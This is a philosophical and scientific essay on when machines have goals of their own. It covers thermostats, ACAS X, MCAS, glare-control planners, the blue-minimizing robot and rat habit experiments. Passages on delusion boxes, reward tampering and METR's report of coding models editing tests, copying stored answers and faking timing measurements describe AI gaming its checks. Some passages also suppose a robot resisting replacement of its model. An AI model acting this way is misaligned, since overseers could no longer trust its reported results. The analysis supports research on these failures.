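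Dretske's question, applied to ACAS X, is why a particular reading causes a particular advisory. It does so because a calculation found that this advisory had the lowest expected cost. The engineers chose the costs and wanted to prevent collisions, so the goal seems to be theirs, as with the thermostat. But an engineer who connects a thermostat to a heater intends that specific connection, while nobody decided that the equipment in the toy version should stay silent at equal heights with 20 seconds left. The engineers' goal explains that entry only together with a comparison that the computer made.

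### A fog rule for pilots

Regulators have written a fog rule like the one in the rule-following aircraft. It uses the *runway visual range*, the distance over which a pilot on the runway's centre line can see its markings or lights. Instruments beside the runway usually measure this distance. Under European rules, a pilot on an instrument approach must not continue below 1,000 feet above the airfield if the reported range is less than the minimum for that approach. For a standard Category I approach, the most basic precision instrument landing, the minimum is at least 550 metres. American airline rules have a similar ban that generally applies from the start of the final approach.

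If the fog thickens after the aircraft has passed that point, the pilot may continue down to a set height, which for Category I is at least 200 feet. The pilot must then climb away unless the runway or its lights are in sight.

The ban has the form of a trigger rule: if the reading is below X, don't continue. It doesn't refer to crashes or compare outcomes, but regulators adopted it because descending in thick fog had killed people. They also had good reason not to rely on each pilot's forecast, because a pilot at the end of a long flight, with passengers waiting to land, may be too optimistic about seeing the runway in time. A fixed rule can therefore serve the goal better than a planner with a poor model.

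A pilot who follows the rule usually knows its purpose. In an emergency, such as a fire on board, the captain may break it because staying in the air is more dangerous than landing in fog. An autopilot that stored only the rule would turn away from the runway even if the cabin were on fire. Its designers could add an exception for fires, but they would then need others for fuel leaks and sick passengers, and they would have to think about the goal to work out each one.

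### Where each account finds the goal

The three accounts agree about very few of these machines. Some entries below apply the accounts to cases their authors did not discuss.

| Machine | Dretske | Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed thermostat | The installer's reasons only | An agent only together with its makers | Borderline |
| ACAS X table | The engineers' reasons only | An agent only together with the process that computed it | Probably an agent |
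| Autopilot with the fog rule | The regulators' and designers' reasons only | An agent only together with its makers | Probably a device |
| Controller that learned its rule and then stopped learning | Reasons of its own | The training process is an agent; the finished rule generally is not | An agent if a goal describes it better than a rule |

Orseau and colleagues use only the record of a machine's behaviour, so their method doesn't depend on who computed the rule. A full list of ACAS X's entries would be enormous, while "avoid collisions with few alerts" is short, as "it wants to win at Go" was for AlphaGo's policy network. The short description helps predict the next advisory, but it doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the equipment or to the engineers.

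Kenton and colleagues suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so an investigator looking for goals should often include that process. Somebody could test this with ACAS X. If pilots began to respond to "climb" by descending, the stored table would still give the old advisories. But if the engineers changed the model and ran the calculation again, it would produce a new table with "climb" and "descend" exchanged.

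But including the makers may attribute goals to too many things. A carpenter who learned that a door opened the other way would put the doorstop on the other side, so the carpenter and doorstop together also adapt. But the carpenter does all the adapting and would be an agent without the doorstop. Much the same is true of the thermostat and its designer. The case for including the creation process is stronger when that process can adapt without people, as machine-learning training can. If the simulated lamp used in training brightens when told to dim, the training will produce a different rule even if no engineer has noticed the change.

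### A controller that trained itself

Dretske's account seems to favour any controller that learned its own rule, but machines can learn in very different ways. In supervised learning, a system adjusts its outputs to match examples of correct ones. A dimmer could learn this way from a record of how a caretaker set the lamp at each level of daylight. In reinforcement learning, a dimmer would try various settings and receive a score for the resulting glare and light.

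In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that supervised learning systems and reinforcement learning systems both meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But he holds that only reinforcement learning systems are agents. Their training depends on the effects of their outputs, so they can use one output to change later inputs and do better over a whole series of actions.

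The blinds over the desk take two minutes to close, so starting them at 2:58 has no benefit until three o'clock. A system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to start them early by linking the later score to the earlier action. One trained by supervised learning copies the caretaker's actions whether or not they reduced glare, so it will learn to start the blinds in time if the caretaker always did, but will learn to be late if the caretaker was always late.

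DeepMind used both methods for AlphaGo. It first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then trained a copy further by playing it against earlier versions and rewarding wins. By Butlin's argument, only the second network's training would make it an agent. Under Orseau's method, "it wants to win at Go" might describe both networks well, since the human players the first network imitates also choose moves that tend to win.

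Dretske attributes the desire for food to the rat, even though evolution gave it the appetite and the experimenter decided when food would appear. If that is right, an engineer's choice of score doesn't by itself prevent a dimmer from having a goal of its own. Ludwig raises a stronger objection than the claim that the goal belongs to whoever designed the score. Ludwig argues that a history of rewards explains how a link arose but doesn't give the system a reason to use it now.

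Most of the remaining disagreement concerns what happens when training ends. Dretske can say that the finished dimmer still has its reasons, because its past hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that it is an agent, because its rule is now fixed. Both can be right if they are answering different questions. The training explains why the dimmer dims the lamp at a given reading, but it doesn't guarantee that the dimmer would keep reducing glare if an electrician crossed its wires.

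Copying is a harder problem for Dretske. Suppose a manufacturer installs the trained rule in a thousand new dimmers. None of them has learned anything, and each has its links because a technician copied a file. If an individual moth gets no reason from the history of its species, the copies should get none from the dimmer that was trained, so only the original would lower the lamp for a reason of its own. Dretske could avoid this by saying that the learning belongs to the rule, not the particular dimmer, so every copy inherits the reason. But a moth's genes are also copies, and they passed through a process that kept what worked, so he would need another ground for denying reasons to the moth.

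## Whether the goal concerns the sensor reading or the world

A dimmer that learns from a score needs an instrument, such as a photocell, to produce the score. If the trained dimmer has a goal of its own, that goal could be to reduce glare for the person at the desk or to get a low reading from the photocell. Ordinarily, the same settings achieve both.

The table lists four goals a glare-reducing machine might have and some events that would achieve one without another. The photocell points down at the desk.

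| Event | Low photocell reading | Dimmer room | Less glare for the person | Comfortable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tapes over the photocell | Yes | No | No | No |
| The person closes their eyes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Someone turns the desk away from the window | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp goes off at night | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The blinds close on a bright afternoon and the lamp gives 500 lux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

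Putting tape over the photocell doesn't help anyone. Even "less glare for the person" is not quite what the installer wanted, because closing their eyes also reduces the glare a person sees. A controller with a loudspeaker could achieve that goal by making so much noise that the person left.

### Glare is not brightness

A dimmer room can also have more glare. Glare depends on both *illuminance*, measured in lux, and *luminance*, which is how bright something looks from a particular direction and is measured in candelas per square metre. A bright source causes more glare if it is large or near the line of sight, and less if its surroundings are also bright, because the eye adapts to them.

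*Evaluation methods and development of a new glare prediction model* (Wienold and Christoffersen, 2006) compares measures of glare with the reports of more than 70 people in Denmark and Germany. Each person read and worked at a computer near a window, then answered questions about glare, while a camera in an identical second room recorded the view from the same position. The luminance of the window accounted for only 12% of the variation in people's answers. An existing index for daylight accounted for 56%, and a new measure, *daylight glare probability*, accounted for 94%. The new measure was developed from these same experiments, which favours it in the comparison but doesn't explain the poor result for window luminance.

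Daylight glare probability estimates the share of people whom the glare would disturb. Giovannini (2019), in *Annual Evaluation of Daylight Discomfort Glare*, gives the equation:

DGP = 5.87 × 10⁻⁵ E + 0.0918 log₁₀(1 + Σ L²ω / (E^1.87 P²)) + 0.16

E is the illuminance at the person's eyes, measured on an upright surface. L is the luminance of a glare source, and ω is its apparent size in steradians. P is a position index, which grows as the source moves away from the line of sight. The sum runs over all the sources in view. According to IES's software manual *Daylight Glare Probability (DGP)*, glare is imperceptible below a DGP of 35%, perceptible from 35 to 40%, disturbing from 40 to 45%, and intolerable above 45%.

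More light at the eyes raises the equation's first term but lowers the second, which measures contrast. Switching off a lamp can therefore raise or lower the result.

Suppose the glass building across the street reflects a patch of sunlight toward the person. The patch has a luminance of 18,000 candelas per square metre and covers 0.03 steradians, about the size of a sheet of A4 paper at a metre and a half. It is in the line of sight, so P is 1. The lamp hangs out of view and adds 300 lux at the person's eyes, on top of 600 from everything else. Now suppose the person instead sits beside a window with white blinds. Its luminance is 3,800 candelas per square metre, close to the average that Wienold and Christoffersen measured for such blinds. It covers 1 steradian, and P is 2.

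| Scene | Light at the eyes | First term | Contrast term | DGP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small bright patch, lamp on | 900 lux | 5.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Small bright patch, lamp off | 600 lux | 3.5% | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| Wide window, lamp on | 3,200 lux | 18.8% | 2.8% | 37.6% |
| Wide window, lamp off | 2,900 lux | 17.0% | 3.2% | 36.2% |

The last column includes the constant 16%. Switching off the lamp reduces the glare a little with the wide window, but makes it slightly worse with the small patch, moving it from imperceptible to perceptible. The person might not notice a change of one percentage point, but a photocell would register a large drop in light even though the glare had not improved.

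The equation may exaggerate the effect of the small patch. In *Critical review of the daylight glare probability and proposal for modification*, Geisler-Moroder and Knoflach point out that the equation squares a source's luminance but not its size, so it gives small, bright sources high glare scores. They question this when the eye can't distinguish such a source from a larger one that sends it the same light. The *unified glare rating*, a measure for lamps, gives even more weight to contrast. It has no term that rises with the overall light, and halving the background luminance adds 2.4 points if the source stays the same.

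A designer might prefer an instrument cheaper than a camera. Wienold describes a simplified version of daylight glare probability that uses only the light at the eyes. *The Adaptation of Daylight Glare Probability to Dynamic Metrics* notes that this kind of approximation works well when a lot of light reaches the eyes, but finds it less accurate for glare from contrast. A controller that relied on this approximation would switch off the lamp in both scenes and record an improvement each time.

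Even a perfect glare meter would not measure comfort. People tolerate mild glare from a window better than the same amount from a lamp, according to earlier studies that Wienold and Christoffersen review. They may also put up with some glare for the view.

### Powers's test

A controller receives only signals from its sensors, not glare or comfort themselves. The engineer William Powers based a theory of behaviour on this fact. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, he summed it up in 1973 as "To behave is to control perception." His diagram in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993) puts a sensor between the quantity outside the system and the signal inside it. The system compares only the signal with its set point, which Powers calls the reference signal.

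Powers began his argument with the way actions vary. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on moves right if it is to the left of the lever, and left if it is to the right. It lifts its paw if the paw is beside the lever and pushes down if the paw is already on top. The same light precedes opposite movements, yet the lever goes down every time. Psychologists who explained behaviour as responses to stimuli had to suppose that other cues adjusted each movement by exactly the right amount. Powers thought it simpler to say that the movements vary in order to keep their result constant.

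This suggested a way to discover what a system controls:

1. Guess which quantity the system controls.
2. Calculate how far a disturbance would move that quantity if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the quantity actually moves.
4. If it moves much less than calculated, the system probably controls it. If not, guess again.

Powers gives the example of a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of one kilogram should raise a limp arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves by only one degree, the soldier is holding it in place. If the soldier then points at a passing helicopter, the arm still resists brief pushes, but over several seconds it moves to follow the helicopter. The soldier now controls the direction he is pointing by changing the set point for his arm. Somebody who turns down a dimmer's set point because the light hurts their eyes is doing much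 the same thing.

The disturbance is essential. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the theory predicts that a system with good control will show no reliable statistical relationship between its input and its output. Someone who only watched the feedback lamp would see a steady reading and a changing output, and might conclude that the two were unrelated.

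One disturbance may not be enough to show whether a device controls the light on a desk. When a cloud cuts the daylight from 900 lux to 300, the trigger lamp comes on and the light on the desk falls by only 100 lux instead of 600, so the lamp seems to control it fairly well. But if the cloud cuts the daylight only to 600 lux, the lamp stays off and the light on the desk falls by the full 300.

### Disturbing the reading instead of the room

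Powers adds that the quantity outside the system stays protected only while the sensor's properties remain constant. An experimenter can use this condition to separate the sensor's reading from the quantity it measures.

Suppose daylight gives the desk 300 lux and the feedback lamp adds 200. Someone covers the sensor with a film that lets through 80% of the light, so its reading falls from 500 to 400. The lamp brightens until it adds 325 lux, which brings the desk to 625 lux and the reading back to 500 (80% of 625). If the lamp had not responded, the reading would have stayed 100 lux lower and the light on the desk would not have changed. The lamp cancelled the film's effect on the reading but made the desk 125 lux brighter, so by Powers's test it controls the reading.

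The test can tell the two apart here because the experimenter can measure both and can reach the sensor. This is usually impossible with an animal's nerves. In *PCT and Engineering Control Theory* (2003), Powers also describes several control systems that act on the same variables in their surroundings, each through its own weighted combination of them. Every system keeps its own signal near its set point, but an observer who sees only the surroundings can't tell what any of them controls.

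Even a clear result doesn't settle what the goal is. Someone reading in dark glasses may also turn the lamp up, and we would still say that they want to see the page, not that they want a certain signal from their eyes. Anything that acts on information will go wrong when the information is wrong. But the reader will take off the glasses once they remember them, whereas the feedback lamp can neither detect the film nor remove it. To find out whether a machine's goal concerns the desk or the sensor reading, we need a machine that can affect either.

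### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera across the scene, and fires a laser at any area whose blue value passes a threshold. Someone who watched it destroy blue objects all day would probably make the mistake of saying that its goal was to rid the world of them.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, which the laser can't damage. Next he fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist having the lens fitted or try to correct for it afterwards. It shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. He also adds a module with human intelligence that understands holograms and lenses, but the module has no control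 over the laser, so the robot behaves as before.

He concludes that the robot has no goal. He calls it a "behavior-executor" and says that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to whoever programmed it. The reasons for the robot's behavior are its maker's, as with Dretske's thermostat.

A defender of Powers's theory objected in the comments that the robot is a control system with a goal, because in the surroundings it was built for, it keeps the number of blue objects at zero by removing any that appear. On this view, the hologram is a disturbance too strong for the robot. The commenter compared the robot to a thermostat with a candle beside it. The candle keeps the sensor at the set temperature while the rest of the room gets colder, but nobody would conclude that the thermostat had stopped controlling anything.

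Alexander replied that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. Another commenter suggested that the robot wants to minimise the blue it *sees*. Alexander answered that a robot with that goal should fire the laser once, at its own camera, and then stay still.

This answer shows that the robot is not a planner with the goal of seeing no blue, because such a planner would consider every means it had. The robot could still be a feedback controller, which uses only the means its builder gave it. The feedback lamp never covers its own sensor either. Powers's test is more useful. If an experimenter adds ordinary blue boxes, the robot removes them, and both the number of blue boxes and the blue in the camera image return to zero. With the inverting lens in place, only the blue in the image returns to zero, and with the hologram, neither does.

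Wei Dai, another commenter, proposed a version of Alexander's robot that plans. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and ranks worlds with fewer blue cells higher. It behaves just like the original. Wei Dai asked what it really wants, since the world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

Commenters disagreed about the camera. One wrote that the robot's goal is less blue in its grid, and that altering the camera would achieve this as well as using the laser, unless the goal also requires the grid to match reality. Another suggested that the robot would look for a mirror and shoot out its own camera. A third thought it would take whatever action left the fewest blue cells in the world according to its current model, and would refuse to let anyone replace that model with a better one.

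Going by Wei Dai's description, the third commenter seems to be right about the camera. The only change the robot's model includes is that shooting a blue cell changes the cell's colour. The camera isn't one of the cells, so the model predicts no benefit from breaking it. The robot might shoot itself in front of a blue-tinted mirror, but only because it mistook its reflection for another blue cell. The commenters who expected it to break its camera were imagining a different machine, one that predicts its next camera image and acts to keep the blue in it low. If that machine's model includes that a broken camera produces no blue, its best plan is to break the camera.

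The two planners can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the robot fills in its grid from the camera and learns from experience how the grid changes. If an accidental knock covers the lens, the grid will also be cleared of blue. A robot that stores this as a fact about the cells rather than about its camera may learn to cover the lens on purpose.

### MCAS

A faulty sensor can lead a machine to do harm even if the machine has not tampered with it. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a thermostat that keeps the heater running however hot the house becomes, because its thermometer is stuck at 67 degrees Fahrenheit. A system on the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness.

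The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it stops producing additional lift. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the larger engine housings on the MAX made it easier than the certification rules allowed to pull the nose up further just before a stall. Boeing's remedy was software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the angle of attack was high, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

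Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, reviewed the accidents and the redesign and found that MCAS had used a single angle-of-attack sensor, and that false data from it had activated the system. Indonesian investigators traced the Lion Air fault to a replacement sensor miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The Ethiopian investigation was still under way when the FAA published its review.

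The false reading set off a cycle:

1. The sensor gave a high angle of attack, and MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
2. The pilots moved the stabilizer back with an electric switch. When they released the switch, MCAS reset.
3. Five seconds later the reading was still high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the part of the tail that the control column moves.

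The aircraft already had a second angle-of-attack sensor, but MCAS did not use it. The redesigned software compares the two sensors and, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, MCAS now disregards them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The FAA also required that MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and that it stop before the stabilizer leaves the pilots with too little control. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that MCAS can never move the stabilizer more than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone. Other changes included a standard warning when the sensors disagree, a monitor that shuts down faulty stabilizer commands, new training, and an additional check of each sensor after repair.

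Comparing the sensors gives MCAS more reliable information about the wing, but would not help if both sensors were wrong by the same amount. The limits on MCAS's commands would still help in that case, because the pilots could fly the aircraft whatever the sensors read. Neither change gives MCAS the goal of a safe flight. The FAA and Boeing left that goal to the pilots and limited the damage MCAS could do by acting on a false reading.

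### Machines that can alter their own inputs

A planner that controls its own sensor needs a different safeguard. Suppose an engineer gives the planning controller a camera beside the person's head, which calculates daylight glare probability, and a motorised lens cap. The glare is now 42%. The controller predicts the following results:

| Action | Score of the next camera image | Glare at the person's eyes |
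|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 42% | 42% |
| Lower the blinds | 30% | 30% |
| Close the lens cap | 16% | 42% |

A black image contains no light and no sources of glare, so its score is just the constant in the equation, 16%, which is the lowest score any image can get. Let s be the glare formula, y the next camera image, x the light that will reach the person's eyes, and E[ ] the value expected from the model. A controller that minimises E[s(y) | action] closes the lens cap, and one that minimises E[s(x) | action] lowers the blinds. The two controllers may have the same model of the room and make the same predictions, differing only in which prediction they score.

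Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau treated this problem formally in a 2011 paper, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents". They imagined highly capable agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own inputs in any way it likes. They compared agents that seek reward, reach goals, predict their inputs or gain knowledge, and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as its designer would expect. That agent has a good reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has written itself.

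In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguished an agent that changes the rule for calculating its reward from one that changes the information the rule uses. One of their remedies for the second problem is to score the agent's best estimate of the situation, based on everything it has observed, instead of its latest input. With the lens cap closed, the controller's best estimate of the glare is still 42%, because the cap doesn't change the sunlight. Closing the cap would also deprive the controller of information it needs later.

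This remedy assumes that the designer can specify what the estimate should be about. A system that learns from scores may never get that information. If the lens cap is never closed during training, the goals "lower the glare" and "lower the score of the image" fit every example equally well. If the system does close the cap and training uses only the score, training will reward the system for doing so.

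Language models trained to write software have done something similar. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that several recent models had sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks without doing the work. Some altered the code that tested their programs, and others found and copied the stored answer that the tests used for checking. In one task, a model that was supposed to make a program run faster interfered with how the evaluator measured time. This changed the measurement but left the program as slow as before, much like the controller closing the lens cap. The models cheated in a minority of attempts across METR's tasks, and a model that cheats on one task may do another honestly, so these cases don't establish that the models pursue scores in general.

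## Experiments that separate habit from goal-directed action

When a language model cheats on one programming task and works honestly on the next, an observer can't be sure what it is pursuing. Psychologists have a similar problem with a hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food. The rat may press because it expects food and wants it. Or past rewards may have taught it the rule "if near the lever, press", which it would follow whether or not it wanted the food. Psychologists call behaviour of this second kind a *habit*.

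Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell these apart in 1990, and defended it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995). They hold that an animal's action calls for an explanation by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it meets two criteria:

- *Belief*: the act depends on what the animal knows about its effects. If pressing no longer produces food, and the rat has had a chance to find this out, it should stop.
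- *Desire*: the act depends on the present value of the result. If the rat no longer wants the food, it should press less, without first having to learn that pressing has become a waste of time.

The belief criterion resembles Kenton's adaptation test. We would apply it to a lamp by crossing the wires, and we would test the desire criterion by sending the person at the desk home. Heyes and Dickinson point out that evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, where even a reflex looks rational, so an experimenter has to arrange unusual conditions.

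### Rats that no longer want the food

To test whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food, an experimenter can make the rat ill after it eats the food, then return the rat to the lever. Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*. The lever must produce nothing during the test. Otherwise, the food that now disgusts the rat would punish each press, and even a rat pressing out of habit would soon learn to stop.

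Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, also controlled for the effects of the illness. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got another food free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

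Pressing without reward gradually discourages any rat, but both groups had that experience, so it can't explain the difference between them. No rat had pressed the lever and received a food that disgusted it, either. The experimental group seems to have combined two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The planning controller similarly combines its model of the room with the fact that nobody is at the desk.

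Longer training seemed to remove rats' sensitivity to the devaluation of a food. Adams reported the effect in 1982, and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual pattern, in which moderately trained rats work less for a devalued food but extensively trained rats keep pressing for it. The standard explanation is that the brain has a goal-directed system and a habit system, and repetition shifts control from the first to the second. Studies of rodents with brain lesions support the existence of separate systems. But extensive training doesn't always produce a habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

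A rat can also fail the test because the experimenter hasn't changed what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have worked for a sugar solution while hungry. If the rats are then made thirsty instead, their behaviour shifts towards the solution over dry pellets only if they have already had both while thirsty. Otherwise they seem not to know what the solution is worth to a thirsty rat, and an experimenter could easily mistake their ignorance for habit. The planning controller would fail in the same way if its camera broke and it had no other way to find out that the person had gone home.

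### Rewards that come anyway

Testing for belief means changing what a press does. An experimenter could hand out free rewards until pressing made no difference, but then the chance of a reward may depend on how fast the rat presses, which makes the schedules hard to compare. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, solved this by dividing time into seconds. He trained 57 rats to press a lever for water, and set one probability of water for a second with a press and another for a second without. The *contingency* is the difference between them:

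ΔP = P(water | press) − P(water | no press)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.1 and 0. In two minutes, a rat gets about 12 drinks if it presses every second and none if it never presses. If the experimenter raises the probability without a press to 0.1, the rat gets about 12 either way. Water still follows a press as often as it did before, so if each reward just strengthened the habit of pressing, the habit would survive. A rat that has learned how much extra water its presses bring should stop pressing, and Hammond's rats did press less when he weakened the contingency.

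This test is easier to pass than outcome devaluation. The rat has to learn the new probabilities by experience, and a simple machine could do the same without representing water. It could keep one running average of its rewards for pressing and another for not pressing, and stop pressing to save effort once both had settled at 0.1. In the devaluation test, the rat has to act on the new value before any such average can change.

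### Chicks in the looking-glass

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested whether chicks could learn to walk away from food to get it. He took 40 chicks that had learned to eat from a cup and put each in a narrow alley nearly two and a half metres long. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick.

For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick starts at a distance d from the cup and walks a distance x toward it, the gap becomes

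d + 2x − x = d + x,

so every step toward the cup makes things worse. The cup started 7.6 cm away, and the chick could reach it only by walking 7.6 cm in the wrong direction. For the other chicks the cup moved half as far, which leaves a gap of d − x/2. They could reach it by walking toward it for 15.2 cm. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others a box that formed the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it.

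Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute for each trial. Chicks that did well started farther from the cup in later trials.

| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | Trials in which the chick reached the cup | Average time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 52 s |
| Cup alone | Twice as far | 35% | 48 s |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 10 s |
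| Cup alone | Half as far | 99% | 4 s |

Some of the unsuccessful chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, every group reached the cup in at least 96% of trials, so the chicks could walk and wanted to eat.

The chicks behaved much like the feedback lamp with its wires crossed, as Hershberger had predicted from Powers's theory. He concluded that a chick selects what it wants to see, a food cup growing larger, and that the difference between that and its present view automatically drives its muscles. Heyes and Dickinson took the experiment as evidence about belief, reasoning that if the chicks had walked toward the cup because they knew this would bring them food, they should have stopped once it no longer did.

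One bird in the moving surroundings, Chick No. 3, succeeded in 54 of his last 60 trials. He turned to face the side wall, stretched his neck up to look above the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape over the cup was straight in front of him. Then he lowered his head and ate. If he lowered it too soon, he chased the cup away like the others. Hershberger says such a chick reorganised the task rather than himself, because he never changed how he approached a cup he could see. But the chick did find another means when the usual one failed, as the planning controller does when it turns the screen because the lamp has jammed. The same chick can have both a reflex for approaching food and a more flexible way of getting it.

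Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food in about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the case of a pigeon that had begun to peck at a small visual signal that always came before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Without food, the signal lost its attraction and the pecking died out. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, the food returned, which made the signal attractive again and restarted the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A rational bird would be unlikely to resume pecking after getting food by not pecking.

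That is a good reply about pigeons that peck at signals, though it concerns a single bird in a different task. Hershberger's results give a more direct reply. Five of the chicks in the moving surroundings averaged 0.9 successes in ten trials a day, and the more active of them still chased the cup to the far end of the alley. A 9% success rate is a poor reason to think that chasing works. Still, these birds were at most two weeks old and had spent most of their lives in small, dark cages, so their failure may be weak evidence of what an adult hen could learn.

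### Attempts to create habits in people

If repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit, researchers should be able to observe the change in people. De Wit and colleagues tried to do so five times between 2011 and 2016.

In their first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. A square on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless they pressed the left pedal, and the right side worked the same way. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and showed them the signals again without shocks. Someone with a habit should still press the pedal for the disconnected wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other wrist, and the drop was not reliably smaller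 after more practice.

In a version of the experiment with unpleasant noises, 72 people each got 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. Unplugging one earpiece cut responses on that side by 79 points. The people with the most practice adjusted about as well as those with the least.

The third attempt used a game in which 43 people learned to respond to symbols by pressing one of two keys to earn fictitious coins. They saw some symbols 160 times over three days and others 32 times on the last day. After a "stock market crash", certain coins took points away, and the symbols appeared in quick succession, which ought to favour habit. The last two attempts repeated the one published experiment that had produced habits in people by extra training. In that experiment, participants with three days' practice kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. Longer training did not produce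 stronger habits in any of these three attempts.

These failures don't show that people lack habits. Even 160 repetitions are few compared with years of reaching for the same light switch, and people in a laboratory know that someone is testing them. But the failures do affect how we interpret it when someone keeps responding for a devalued result, as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do. De Wit and colleagues think this may reflect weak goal-directed control rather than an overactive habit system. The test can't distinguish the two, because it only measures which system controls the response.

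Later work has not removed the difficulty. Instead of devaluation, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test in which responding prevents the reward, but it failed to detect habit induction in humans (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. For example, someone who keeps pressing for crisps after eating a bowl of them may still want more.

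People can also know what an action does without acting on it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes a procedure much like Hammond's. In each second, participants could press a space bar or not, and they occasionally won 25 pence. After every two-minute block, they judged how far pressing had caused the wins. These judgments let researchers measure what a person believes separately from whether the belief controls the pressing, which they can't do with a rat.

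### Stored values and fresh calculations

Engineers who build learning machines can choose between two methods that resemble habit and goal-directed action. *Model-free* reinforcement learning stores a value for each action in each situation, and revises it whenever the machine takes that action. In the simplest version,

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where Q is the stored value, r is the latest reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Q summarises how well the action has paid in the past, but the machine keeps no record of what the action led to or why that was worth anything.

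*Model-based* reinforcement learning keeps those two things separately and combines them when it has to choose:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a has outcome o, and U(o) is the outcome's current value. The sum is over all possible outcomes. The probabilities correspond to the rat's belief and the values to its desire.

Suppose a model-free dimmer and a model-based dimmer have both learned that dimming the lamp in a bright room has a value of 0.8. The model-free dimmer's value is the average score it has received for doing so. The model-based dimmer multiplies the probability that dimming relieves the glare, 0.8, by the value of relief, which is 1 while somebody is at the desk. To avoid pointless changes, both dim the lamp only if the value is above 0.1.

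The person then leaves for good. On the next bright morning, the model-based dimmer's camera shows an empty chair, so relief from glare is worth nothing. The value of dimming is 0.8 × 0, or zero, and the dimmer does not dim the lamp. The model-free dimmer still has a stored value of 0.8 for dimming, so it dims the lamp. It gets a score of zero and, with a learning rate of 0.2, reduces the stored value by a fifth.

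| Times the lamp has dimmed for nobody | Model-free value | Model-based value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 |

After ten useless dimmings, the model-free dimmer stops because the value it assigns to dimming is below 0.1. Without new scores, it would keep dimming indefinitely, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a disconnected lever.

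Crossing the wires distinguishes the two dimmers less clearly, because both need new experience before they can adjust. But a single update to what the model-based dimmer has learned about the wiring corrects its predictions for every goal, while the model-free dimmer has to revise its stored values one at a time.

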